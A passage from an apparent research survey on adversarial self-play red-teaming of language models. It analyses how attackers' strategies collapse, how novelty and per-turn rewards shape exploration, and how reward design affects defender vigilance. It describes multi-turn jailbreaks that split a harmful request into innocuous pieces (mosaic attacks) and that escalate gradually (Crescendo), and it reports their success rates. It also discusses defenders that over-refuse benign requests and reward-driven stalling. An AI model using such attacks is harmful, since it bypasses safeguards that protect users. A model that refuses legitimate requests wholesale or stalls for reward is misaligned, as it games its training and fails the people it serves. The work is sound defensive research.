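Once the attacker succeeds regularly, a reward for success gives it no reason to vary its methods. Suppose it uses pattern A in a share *p* of its attempts and pattern B in the rest, and the two succeed at rates *a* and *b*. Its overall success rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If *x* is the log-odds of choosing A, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), then the success rate changes with *x* at the rate

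$$p(1-p)(a-b)$$

Suppose attack A works 60% of the time and attack B works 50% of the time. Whatever mix of the two the attacker uses, training keeps pushing it towards A, because its success rate is highest when it never uses B.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also makes it hard for a rarely used pattern to recover. When both patterns are equally common, a ten-point difference in success rate gives a push of 0.025. If B's success rate rose to 90%, giving it a 30-point lead, but B appeared in only 1% of attempts, the push towards it would be about 0.003.

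Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give two reasons why the attacker's attacks lack variety. Maximising success pushes the attacker towards repeating the same few attacks. And even if its output stays somewhat random, it gets no reward for trying new ones. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model increases variety, but makes the attacks less effective if the reference model is a poor attacker.

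This narrowing also affects the defender, which trains against only one kind of attack at a time.

### AdvGRPO's two failed remedies

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that AdvGRPO's attackers tended to collapse onto a narrow set of approaches. The paper tests two remedies based on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its options for the next token and is zero when the model is certain.

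One remedy was a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens of the attack, which usually show the approach the attacker has chosen. The bonus applied only when average entropy was below a set limit, and it increased when the attacker was earning little reward. It was difficult to tune: with a maximum weight of 0.1, entropy stayed at a moderate level, but with 0.15 it grew out of control and the attacks became incoherent.

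The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. Instead of adding a bonus, it strengthens one kind of update and weakens the other so that their net effect on entropy is close to zero. It made only small adjustments because the two kinds of update were already nearly balanced.

The researchers compared the remedies by training three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1 defender in single-turn episodes. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test request. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the attacks share, and embedding distance measures how much they differ in meaning.

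| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by about ten points. OPEFO changed little. In the samples the researchers read, the attackers with OPEFO and with no remedy almost always used the same kind of framing and varied only the phrasing. The entropy bonus produced more kinds of framing, but the underlying approach stayed much the same.

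All three attackers in the table had already been trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety training removed. The paper states that entropy falls steadily without a remedy. However, the OPEFO run started at an entropy of 0.89, below the 1.02 at which the attacker with no remedy finished. If the runs started at the same level, the attacker with no remedy narrowed its approach even though its token entropy didn't fall overall, which would help explain why controlling entropy didn't work.

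An attacker that uses a narrow range of attacks may also leave gaps in the defender's training. On DAN, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time against AdvGRPO's defender when both players had 7 billion parameters, and 10.3% of the time against the defender trained with Paulus and colleagues' method. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests the narrow range of attacks as a possible cause. It also recommends stopping training once the attack reward levels off, because continuing could overfit the defender to those attacks. It proposes but doesn't test three remedies: a reward for new strategies, a wider choice of instructions for the attacker, and a more varied set of defenders.

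### Opponents that learn or differ

A defender that learns can make a repeated attack stop working. In the calculation above, training the defender against pattern A lowers *a*. Once *a* falls below *b*, the attacker's reward favours B.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect by training one Self-RedTeam attacker in self-play and another against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by similarity in meaning. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks against the fixed defender, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of strategies, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 against the fixed defender.

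Training against a learning opponent did not by itself keep attacks diverse. When Liu and colleagues removed the players' private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all the versions they compared. AdvGRPO's joint training also included a learning defender, and its paper still reports that attack variety tended to collapse, although the detailed measurements come from training against a fixed defender.

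The choice of opponent also affected results in the simulated sports. Bansal and colleagues found that if each agent always faced its opponent's latest version, one side could pull ahead early and the other would never recover. They therefore drew opponents at random from earlier versions. Among humanoid wrestlers, those trained only against the latest version won 25% of their matches against the other groups, while those trained against versions from the more recent half of the training history won 63%. For ants, drawing from the whole history worked best, with a win rate of 50%, compared with 34% for the latest version alone. Training three separate wrestlers as a pool of opponents also helped the humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

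GPT-Red trains against a population of defenders. In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary experiments, attackers that faced a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Adding defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack created an incentive to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

This incentive depends on whether the attacker can tell the defenders apart. Suppose there are nine defenders. A general attack works on each of them 60% of the time, while a specialised attack works 80% of the time on its own target and 10% on the others. An attacker that can query its opponent before attacking does best with the matching specialised attack. If it can't, a specialised attack succeeds about 18% of the time on average, so the general attack is better. A population also makes no difference if one general attack works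 on every defender as well as the attack specialised for that defender.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which indicates that the attacker had adapted to its opponents. This test shows that the attacks varied between defenders, but an attacker could still use just one approach for each. Wallace and colleagues judge variety within a single environment by reading the attacks, and don't report a diversity score.

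### Novelty bonuses

A designer can also reward variety directly. Hong and colleagues did this in curiosity-driven red-teaming, which gives the attacker a bonus for attacks unlike its earlier ones. For an attack *x* written in response to an instruction *z*, with *y* as the target's reply, the attacker maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

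Here *R* measures how harmful the reply is, and *D*_KL penalizes drift from a reference model. The third term is an entropy bonus, larger for attacks to which the model assigns low probability. The two terms *B*ᵢ reward novelty. One falls as the attack shares more wording with earlier attacks, and the other as it becomes closer to them in meaning. The program records every attack, so repeating one reduces its bonus.

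Hong and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to make fixed target models produce toxic text. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the attacker trained with the bonus was about as successful as attackers trained without it, and its attacks were far more varied. Against targets that follow instructions, it was more successful and its attacks were more varied. Rewarding variety in the target's replies worked less well, because an attacker can draw out varied replies by reusing old attacks. These experiments used single messages and defenders that didn't learn, so they don't show how the bonus would work in self-play.

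A novelty bonus generally isn't potential-based, so it can change what the attacker aims for. Suppose a successful attack earns 1, a completely new attack earns a bonus of 0.5, and a familiar one earns no bonus. A familiar attack that works 40% of the time then has an expected reward of 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a new attack that never works. Forbes and colleagues describe a similar problem in which an agent rewarded for seeing things it couldn't predict became "addicted" to a screen of random images. An attacker could earn the novelty bonus by writing nonsense, although the penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages this.

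The designer can fade the novelty bonus to zero or convert it to potential-based form. Forbes and colleagues prove that a potential can depend on the whole history of training, which a novelty bonus requires, and they provide methods for converting bonuses that don't depend on future events. In the simplest version, without discounting, the potential is the running total of the bonuses and returns to zero at the end of the episode. If an attacker earns bonuses of 0.3 and 0.2 in the first two turns, it loses 0.5 in the last, so novelty adds nothing to its total reward. In two small grid environments, conversion kept agents from settling on inferior policies and sometimes sped up training.

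For language-model attackers, converting the bonus into a potential-based reward may remove most of its benefit. In a single-turn episode, the program would add the bonus and subtract it in the same turn. In longer conversations, the converted bonus would leave the average update unchanged under standard GRPO or full reward-to-go, as any potential-based reward would. To push an attacker towards new attacks with these methods, the designer has to change the attacker's objective, at least temporarily.

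A novelty bonus may be acceptable if the designer wants a broad collection of attacks for training the defender, since novelty is then part of the real objective. But if only the attacker receives the bonus, the two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, and guarantees for zero-sum games don't automatically apply.

### Whether per-turn rewards improve exploration

Per-turn rewards can help an attacker find its first success because they distinguish between failed attempts, but they also steer it towards whatever the judge counts as progress. For example, AdvGRPO's reward for the attacker's messages depends partly on whether they follow the strategy in its instructions. A message with full marks for coherence and faithfulness to the goal scores 1 if it follows that strategy completely and 0.5 if it ignores it, so the attacker gets less reward for finding a different approach. *Learning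 to Attack and Defend* attributes the lack of variety to GRPO favouring whatever already works, but the strategy mark could also contribute.

What the judge reads also determines which attacks the attacker can discover. A judge that scores each reply separately can miss an attack spread over several turns, which La Malfa and colleagues call a mosaic attack, so the attacker has no reason to try one. Their judge scores the whole conversation, and their attackers learned to combine individually harmless fragments. Mosaic attacks could also earn a terminal reward for the whole conversation, but only after the attacker had completed one.

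Bansal and colleagues' results support using dense rewards early and then removing them, but an attacker may need them again as the defender improves, because successes become rare and the outcome reward provides less signal. A designer could increase the weight of the progress reward when the attack success rate falls, much as AdvGRPO increases its entropy bonus when the attacker performs poorly. However, this would also bring back the attacker's incentive to satisfy the judge instead of causing the failure.

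## How rewards affect the defender's vigilance

The attacker's exploration determines which attacks the defender faces in training. How carefully the defender looks for them depends on its own rewards and on how the attacker responds to those rewards. Vigilance is the defender's tendency to keep checking for an attack, even late in a conversation and when attacks are rare. The drawback of checking is that the defender may suspect an honest request and answer it late, partly or not at all.

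### A game of checking

A small game illustrates the problem, although it does not exactly match any training system described so far. The attacker sends either an attack or a harmless request. The defender does not know which it is and either checks the request or answers it without checking. If the request is an attack, checking always reveals it. The table gives the defender's payoffs, and the attacker's payoffs are their negatives.

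| | Attack | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks | *b* | −*c* |
| Defender doesn't check | −*L* | 0 |

Here *b* is the bonus for catching an attack, *L* the loss from missing one, and *c* the cost of checking a harmless request. Let *q* be the share of requests that are attacks and *p* the share that the defender checks. At equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between its two options, since otherwise it would always choose the better one and the opponent could exploit that. The defender is indifferent when

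$$qb - (1-q)c = -qL, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{c}{b+c+L}$$

and the attacker is indifferent when

$$(1-p)L - pb = pc, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{L}{b+c+L}$$

| Rewards | Checking rate | Attack rate | Attacks that succeed | Successful attacks per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 1, *b* = *c* = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| *L* raised to 4 | 80% | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| *b* raised to 2.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 75% | 9.4 |

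Raising the penalty for a missed attack makes the defender more vigilant, but raising the bonus for catching one makes it less vigilant. If the defender kept checking half of all requests after the bonus rose to 2.5, the attacker would lose an average of 0.75 per attack and gain an average of 0.25 per harmless request. The attacker would therefore attack less often, fewer checks would catch an attack, and the defender would reduce its checking to 25% of requests.

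The larger bonus still reduces the number of successful attacks per 100 requests, but only because the attacker tries less often. Against a fixed set of test attacks, this defender would miss 75%, compared with 50% before.

### If the payoffs do not cancel

Game theorists have long studied conflicts of this kind as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications to arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance. Many of these games are not zero-sum. For example, a fine need not benefit the inspector as much as it hurts the offender.

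When the players have separate payoffs, each player's rate depends only on the opponent's payoffs. The next table starts from *L* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0.5 and splits the larger catching bonus into its two halves.

| What changes | Checking rate | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25% |
| Defender gains 2.5 for catching an attack | 50% | 12.5% |
| Attacker loses 2.5 when caught | 25% | 25% |
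| Both | 25% | 12.5% |

A bonus for catching attacks does not by itself change the defender's vigilance, but it does deter the attacker. A zero-sum reward automatically adds a matching loss for the attacker, and that larger loss lowers the defender's vigilance. A designer can therefore reward catches without weakening vigilance by giving the bonus to the defender alone, though the game is then no longer zero-sum.

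The best-known version of this argument is Tsebelis (1990), *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, which models crime as a game between criminals and the police. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the standard equilibrium. If a crime gains the criminal *G* and carries a penalty *P*, the police inspect with probability *G*/*P*. If an inspection costs the police *k* and catching a criminal earns them *r*, the crime rate is *k*/*r*. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the inspection rate but does not change the crime rate. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that the argument holds only in some cases, depending on how the players' payoffs are linked.

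People only partly behave as the theory predicts. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, divided 200 people into citizens, who could steal from each other, and inspectors, who could pay to detect thieves. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but they also increased inspections, which should not happen at equilibrium. An earlier experiment by Rauhut had confirmed the prediction that harsher punishment leads to fewer inspections. A learning model may likewise respond to its own reward before its opponent has adjusted, so a bonus for catches could raise vigilance for a while and lower it later.

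### When the designer sets the attack rate

The surprising effect of the catching bonus occurs only if the attacker can choose how often to attack, which it can't do in most of the systems described earlier. Self-RedTeam comes closest to the illustration's payoffs, because its attacker gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. However, its training program decides whether each seed prompt is harmful or benign, and the revision reward discourages the attacker from changing a prompt from one type to the other. AdvGRPO also sets the share of attacks in each defender batch.

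With a fixed attack rate, the defender should check whenever it estimates the probability of an attack to be above *c*/(*b* + *c* + *L*). In the starting example, this threshold is 25%. Raising *b* to 2.5 lowers it to 12.5%, so in this case the bonus makes the defender more vigilant. Increasing *L* by the same amount would have the same effect.

The training algorithm can remove even this influence. If a designer groups the defender's replies by request, as MAGIC does for attacks, an attack group contains the rewards *b* and −*L*, and a harmless group contains −*c* and 0. GRPO's normalisation discards the size of the difference within each group. If the defender can't yet tell attacks from harmless requests, an attack group therefore increases checking by as much as a harmless group reduces it. The defender learns to check more if attacks make up over half of the groups and less if they make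 up under half, whatever the values of *b*, *c* and *L*. A designer using this method would have to control vigilance by changing the mix of requests or weighting the groups.

When La Malfa and colleagues normalise rewards, they subtract a separate baseline for each seed prompt and turn but divide by one scale for all of a player's rewards, so a larger penalty still produces a larger update.

### When attacks become rare

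Even when the attacker chooses freely, the two sides may never settle at the equilibrium rates. When attacks are common, checking is worthwhile, so the defender checks more often. Attacks then stop being worthwhile and become rare, so the defender checks less until attacking is worthwhile again. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, strategies spread when they do better than average, and in very large populations the crime and inspection rates cycle around the equilibrium without approaching it.

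In smaller populations, random fluctuations eventually push the rates so far from equilibrium that one strategy dies out. Since the players only copy one another, a lost strategy can't return. Crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties, while heavy penalties and penalties barely larger than the gain tended to eliminate it. Reinforcement learning differs from this population model, but a defender that has almost stopped checking may also be slow to start again when attacks return, just as an attacker has trouble recovering a strategy it rarely uses.

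A defender that could commit to a strategy in advance would avoid the decline. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and keeps to it. In the starting example, if the defender committed to checking 51% of requests, the attacker would get 0.235 from attacking and 0.255 from sending harmless requests, so it would never attack. The defender's average loss would rise only from 0.25 to 0.255. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a similar result for inspections spread over several periods, where an inspector that can commit to its equilibrium strategy keeps the other side acting legally as long as inspections remain.

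A released model is committed in this sense, since its behaviour stays fixed until the next update. However, self-play doesn't reward the defender for becoming committed. While the attacker sends only harmless requests, every check reduces the defender's reward by 0.5 and brings no benefit, so each update lowers the checking rate. Keeping attacks above the 25% threshold in the training data would prevent this, because checking would then always increase the defender's expected reward.

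*Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) shows that when the players have separate payoffs and the inspector moves first, strengthening the inspector's incentive to enforce the law increases violations.

### Harm that no single turn contains

*Recursive Inspection Games* treats a violation as something that happens within one period. In a conversation, there may be no such period. In the mosaic attacks that La Malfa and colleagues study, every turn is safe on its own but the whole conversation is harmful. If the attacker's message in turn *t* is *x*ₜ, the defender's reply is *y*ₜ and the conversation has *N* turns, then

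$$\text{LocalBad}(x_t, y_t) = 0 \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \text{Fail}(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_N, y_N) = 1$$

LocalBad equals 1 if a turn would be harmful by itself, and Fail equals 1 if the complete conversation is.

A defender rewarded for the safety of each reply can earn the maximum reward and still lose such a game. In the earlier example, the defender leaks a four-digit door code one digit at a time. Suppose the judge scores each digit as harmless. The table compares the rewards that training would assign to the four replies under different rules.

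| Rule | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the harm in that reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final outcome, credited to every reply | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Change in progress, counting digits | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Change in progress, counting only the complete code | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Under the first rule, the leaking defender earns as much as one that refuses all four requests, and more if the reward also includes helpfulness. The other rules penalise the leak but train different kinds of vigilance. The second and third discourage every reply, including the three that would have been harmless if the defender had refused the last request. The fourth penalises only the reply that completes the code, so the defender can keep helping until then. The fourth rule works only if the judge reads the whole conversation and recognises which reply completes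 the code.

### Why a fixed window fails

Many systems limit how much of a conversation the defender or judge can read. La Malfa and colleagues prove that no fixed window of recent messages is enough in general if conversations can be longer than the window.

Suppose a parcel depot's door code is the same as its bay number, and the defender fails if it leaves an attacker able to open the door. An attacker's first message reveals that they know this about the code, while an honest customer's first message asks about opening hours. After that, both send identical messages, ending with a request for the bay number. Answering helps the customer but lets the attacker open the door.

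A defender that can no longer see the first message must treat the two requests alike. If it answers with probability *p*, then *p* is both the chance that it helps the customer and the chance that the attack succeeds. To rule out a successful attack, it has to refuse both requests. The attacker can always create this situation, because it can send a prepared series of messages whatever the defender replies.

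The same argument applies to a judge that sees only the shared messages. It has to give the two final replies the same score, so its rewards can't teach the defender to distinguish them, even if the defender reads everything.

The proof covers windows that contain the user's messages but not the defender's own replies. A defender that could reread its replies might carry information forward, for instance by repeating an important detail in every turn. The theorem also shows only that such conversations exist, not how common they are. The problem doesn't arise when the window is as long as the conversation, as in three-turn training where the defender reads every message.

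### What a running memory must retain

Instead of keeping every message, the defender can update a summary each turn, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman. The summary must be enough to determine whether the conversation could still end in failure if the defender answers the current request and refuses everything afterwards. Two conversations that differ in this respect must never lead to the same summary.

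With such a memory, the defender can prevent every failure by refusing the requests marked as unsafe to answer and helping with the rest. If the defender answered any requests in a conversation, the last one was marked as safe and the defender refused everything after it, so the conversation can't have failed. If the defender answered nothing, the proof assumes that a conversation made up only of refusals is harmless.

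To remain helpful, the defender must also be able to safely answer the requests that honest users need answered. If several conversations lead to the same summary, one reply must be useful in all of them. No memory can distinguish an honest conversation from an attack if the two are identical throughout.

The defender's memory may need to distinguish many situations. Suppose an attack needs *m* pieces and the conversation may last at least 2*m* turns. The defender must track which pieces have already appeared, and there are 2^*m* possible combinations. With four pieces, for example, suppose the memory were in the same state after pieces 1 and 2 as after pieces 1 and 3. If the attacker then sent pieces 3 and 4, the first conversation would contain all four pieces and the second would still lack piece 2, but the defender couldn't tell them apart. Four pieces require 16 states and 20 require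 about a million. Storage is still easy, because the memory needs only *m* bits, one for each piece.

It can be harder to recognise that the pieces form something harmful. If the defender can only ask an outside oracle whether a combination is harmful, and the answers follow no pattern, it may need about a million queries to check 20 remembered items. If adding an item never makes a harmful combination harmless, one query about all 20 is enough to tell whether any combination of them is harmful.

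A real memory will make mistakes. If it marks an unsafe request as safe with probability at most δ in any situation, the chance of failure over *N* turns is at most *N*δ. An error rate of 1% limits the chance of failure to 3% over three turns but only to 50% over 50 turns. Limiting it to 1% over 50 turns would require an error rate of 0.02%. Marking a safe request as risky reduces helpfulness, but under additional assumptions the share lost does not grow with the length of the conversation.

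These limits depend on the error rate in the worst situation, whereas training rewards measure an average. If a dangerous combination appears in one in a thousand training conversations, missing it every time lowers the defender's average reward by only a thousandth of the penalty. An attacker can then use that combination in every conversation. Self-play helps only if the attacker finds the combination during training.

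La Malfa and colleagues also show how uncertainty about the dangerous combination leads to needless refusals. Suppose there are 20 possible pieces, an unknown set of four is harmful, and each labelled example contains at most eight pieces. A defender that has seen only ten examples and must be certain to catch the harmful set would have to refuse an average of at least 71% of all four-piece combinations even though they are safe.

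### Defenders before and after training

La Malfa and colleagues trained attackers and defenders on three open models using 815 harmful seed prompts and 900 benign ones. They kept 100 of each for testing and also tested on AdvBench and WildJailbreak. The next table gives attack success rates for three pairings and the share of benign prompts the defender refused before and after training. Results for trained players are averages over three checkpoints saved during training.

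| Model and test | Both untrained | Trained attacker only | Trained defender only | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, held-out seeds | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% | 0% → 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, AdvBench | 22.4% | 26.4% | 7.1% | 1.9% → 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, WildJailbreak | 15.4% | 17.8% | 7.3% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B, held-out seeds | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% | 0% → 5.8% |
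| Gemma4-26B-A4B, AdvBench | 69.9% | 80.3% | 52.5% | 0% → 5.5% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B, WildJailbreak | 42.1% | 50.8% | 36.2% | 0.1% → 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, held-out seeds | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% | 0% → 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, AdvBench | 6.0% | 8.1% | 2.2% | 21.7% → 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WildJailbreak | 6.0% | 8.4% | 3.8% | Not reported |

Every trained defender resisted more attacks on average. Qwen's improvements on AdvBench and WildJailbreak were statistically significant at all three checkpoints. Gemma's were significant in five of these six comparisons, and DeepSeek's in only one.

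Part of the improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, training lowered the attack success rate against Gemma by 5.9 percentage points but raised its benign refusal rate by 10.5 points. That refusal rate also varied widely between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The tradeoff was better for Qwen, where training roughly halved successful attacks and raised the benign refusal rate by about 5 points.

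The AdvBench results provide little evidence about new attack goals, because 475 of the 520 goals were among the training seeds. WildJailbreak had no such overlap, but many of its goals may be impossible to reach with a mosaic attack, which would lower the attack success rate against any defender. One model rewrote 40,000 of these goals as sets of smaller requests, but a second model classified only 38.8% of the results as keeping the original meaning.

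A further test on Qwen's strongest checkpoint measured how well the trained defender resisted a trained attacker as well as an untrained one. Across AdvBench and WildJailbreak, training the defender reduced the untrained attacker's success rate from 18.6% to 8.2% and the trained attacker's from 23.5% to 10.9%. The defender's refusal rate on benign requests rose from 2.1% to 7.4%.

La Malfa and colleagues' design does not isolate the effect of the reward, because every training run combined a final verdict with turn rewards based on changes in progress. The runs also differed in their learning rates, group sizes and rules for selecting conversations. The results do not test the checking game either, since the researchers fixed the numbers of harmful and benign seeds. The attacker also received a reward of −1 in every benign conversation, whether or not the defender refused, so it had no incentive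 to provoke false alarms.

### When the defenders refuse

Refusal rates by turn measure vigilance late in a conversation more directly. The next table shows how often one checkpoint of each defender refused the untrained attacker's messages on WildJailbreak.

| Model | Untrained: turns 1, 2, 3 | Trained: turns 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27%, 43%, 54% | 42%, 62%, 74% |
| Gemma | 3%, 4%, 7% | 2%, 8%, 22% |
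| DeepSeek | 13%, 5%, 2% | 18%, 11%, 9% |

Qwen's defender refused 15 to 20 percentage points more often in every turn, including the first. Gemma's still answered nearly all opening messages but refused three times as many final ones. DeepSeek's still refused less often as the conversation went on, but the decline was smaller than before.

Gemma's pattern is what we would expect from a defender that helps until an answer would complete the attack. It doesn't prove that Gemma uses the earlier messages, because final requests may look more suspicious even when read alone. A better test, modeled on the proof about fixed windows, would put the same final request after a harmful opening and after a harmless one. If the defender refused only after the harmful opening, it would have to be using the earlier messages. Gemma also refused more benign requests, so it may simply have become more cautious.

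The defenders rarely pointed out that an attacker had split up a harmful request, and they did so less often after training. For Qwen, the share fell from 6.2% to 4.4%. They may still have used the earlier messages, since a model can refuse without explaining why.

### An unfamiliar multi-turn attack

Vigilance learned against mosaic attacks did not transfer reliably to Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually and builds each request on the previous reply. La Malfa and colleagues used the untrained version of each model to run Crescendo attacks for 260 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The attacker could take up to ten successful steps and could go back and rephrase up to ten times when the defender refused.

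| Model | Success against untrained defender | Success against trained defender | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28% | 27% | 0.82 |
| Gemma | 73% | 61% | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek | 6.5% | 5.8% | 0.85 |

Only Gemma's defender clearly improved, but Crescendo still succeeded against it in most attempts. Qwen's defender had halved the success of mosaic attacks on WildJailbreak but gained almost nothing against Crescendo. Crescendo's success rate against DeepSeek was already so low that 260 prompts could hardly have revealed an improvement.

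Unlike the training attacks, Crescendo lasts longer than three turns, its requests grow openly more harmful, and the attacker can retry after a refusal. Retrying could matter most against the Qwen defender, which relies on frequent refusals throughout the conversation, because the attacker can rephrase and continue after each one.

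## Stalling, empty attacks and blanket refusal

A defender that refuses often can score well on safety without recognising any attacks. A defender can also score well without doing its task by prolonging the conversation, and an attacker can do so by sending harmless messages. Simple arithmetic can show whether a reward favours such behaviour, but a model may still not learn it in training. The parcel assistant examples are calculations, not observations.

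### Paying the defender to keep going

A survival reward goes to the defender for every turn it gets through. Suppose the parcel assistant receives 0.1 per turn and loses 1 if it reveals the door code. It can close the conversation after two turns, with a 5% risk of a breach, or stretch it to 20 turns, for example by repeatedly asking for another reference number, with a 60% risk of a breach in the last turn.

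| | Close after 2 turns | Continue for 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Survival pay | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Expected loss from a breach | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Total | 0.15 | 1.40 |
| Terminal reward alone | −0.05 | −0.60 |

With the terminal reward alone, closing the conversation early scores higher, but adding a survival reward for each turn reverses the ranking. The 18 extra turns add 1.80 in survival reward and only 0.55 in expected loss. Even if the breach in turn 20 were certain, the defender would finish with a total reward of 1.00. In this example, the survival reward would have to fall below about 0.03 per turn for closing early to score higher again. If conversations can go on indefinitely, any positive survival reward per turn eventually outweighs the penalty.

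In a zero-sum game, the attacker's total is −0.15 in the short conversation and −1.40 in the long one, so it does better in the short one. If it can leave after one turn without attacking, it loses only 0.10. The survival reward therefore discourages the attacker from trying the long attack, even though that is the one that usually works. How long the conversation lasts depends on which player can end it.

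Bansal and colleagues observed similar behaviour in their goalkeepers, which stood without defending. A designer can prevent this by subtracting the accumulated survival reward at the end of the episode, which turns it into potential-based shaping. The totals then return to −0.05 and −0.60, and the survival reward no longer changes what training favours on average.

### Discounting and delay

Discounting can reward delay even when the defender gets no reward for surviving each turn. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and training applies it once per turn, including the turn of the breach. A breach penalty of 1 then lowers the defender's return from the start of the episode by 0.86 if the breach happens in turn 3, but by only 0.36 if it happens in turn 20.

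If the defender deals with the attack in turn 3 and has an even chance of stopping it, its expected loss is 0.43. If it stalls until a certain breach in turn 20, its loss is only 0.36, so training would favour stalling even though it always fails.

The attacker has the opposite incentive. An attack that finishes in turn 20 has to succeed about 2.4 times as often as one that finishes in turn 3 to be worth the same. An attack that finishes in turn 3 and works 40% of the time is worth 0.34, while one that finishes in turn 20 and works 90% of the time is worth 0.32. An attacker trained this way may neglect slow attacks, and its defender would then get little practice against them.

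If the defender instead earns a discounted bonus for keeping the code secret, it gains by ending the conversation quickly, even with an honest customer who still needs help.

These effects disappear without discounting, and they are small in short conversations. In a three-turn conversation, the penalty for a breach in the last turn is still 90% of the penalty for one in the first.

### The value of a draw

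Some games can also end in a draw. In attack training, the designer might count a conversation as a draw if it reaches the turn limit with the code still secret but the customer's question unanswered.

Suppose a win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a draw is worth *d*. A player can either commit itself, which wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses, or stall until the game is drawn. Committing is better when

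$$p - (1-p) > d, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{1+d}{2}$$

If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a player should commit only if it has a better than even chance of winning. A weaker player with a 30% chance expects −0.4 from committing and 0 from stalling. If the designer lowers the value of a draw for that player to −0.5, the threshold falls to 25% and committing becomes worthwhile.

In a zero-sum game, however, the opponent earns 0.5 from the same draw. It should commit only if its chance of winning is above 75%, so the designer has moved the incentive to stall from one player to the other. Making a draw bad for both players requires payoffs that don't add up to a constant.

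The designer can avoid draws by counting every conversation without a breach as a win for the defender. The defender then wins whenever it stalls until the conversation ends.

### A word game with draws

In an early experiment with language models, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B on a game called Adversarial Taboo, mainly to improve their reasoning. The attacker knows a secret word, which it may not say, and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The defender has one guess at the word, and wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If neither side has won after five turns, the game is a draw.

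The attacker's total reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the defender's is the negative of that. By the calculation above, a defender that is less than 50% sure of the word does better to keep asking for hints, as long as it can avoid saying the word by accident.

Cheng and colleagues spread the result over the turns, with later turns receiving more because they are closer to the deciding mistake or guess. Each turn counts for 80% as much as the one after it. If the shares add up to 1, as the paper intends, the winner's turns earn 0.44 and 0.56 in a two-turn game, and 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.30 in a five-turn game. (The printed formula gives slightly smaller shares, which add up to 0.74 and 0.91.)

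The paper points out that this encourages players to win in fewer turns. The shares add up to 1, so a quick win earns the same total as a slow one. But the training method uses only a turn's own share as its advantage, so it reinforces each turn of a two-turn win more strongly than each turn of a five-turn win.

Cheng and colleagues also train each player only on the games that player won, because they found that negative advantages could make training unstable. In effect, a draw is worth no more than a loss. A defender with a 30% chance of guessing correctly wins a game to learn from 30% of the time if it guesses, and never if it stalls. This removes the incentive to play for a draw, but the players also learn nothing directly from their mistakes.

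In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, both the games and the players' messages became shorter over the three rounds of training. This is the opposite of stalling, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the reward, the selection of games or the models' growing skill. The researchers also didn't study whether the models had learned to cheat or bluff.

### Charging both players for time

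A designer might try to discourage stalling by charging both players for every turn. If the attacker's terminal reward is *R*, the charge is *c* and the conversation lasts *T* turns, the payoffs are

$$J_{\text{attacker}} = R - cT, \qquad J_{\text{defender}} = -R - cT$$

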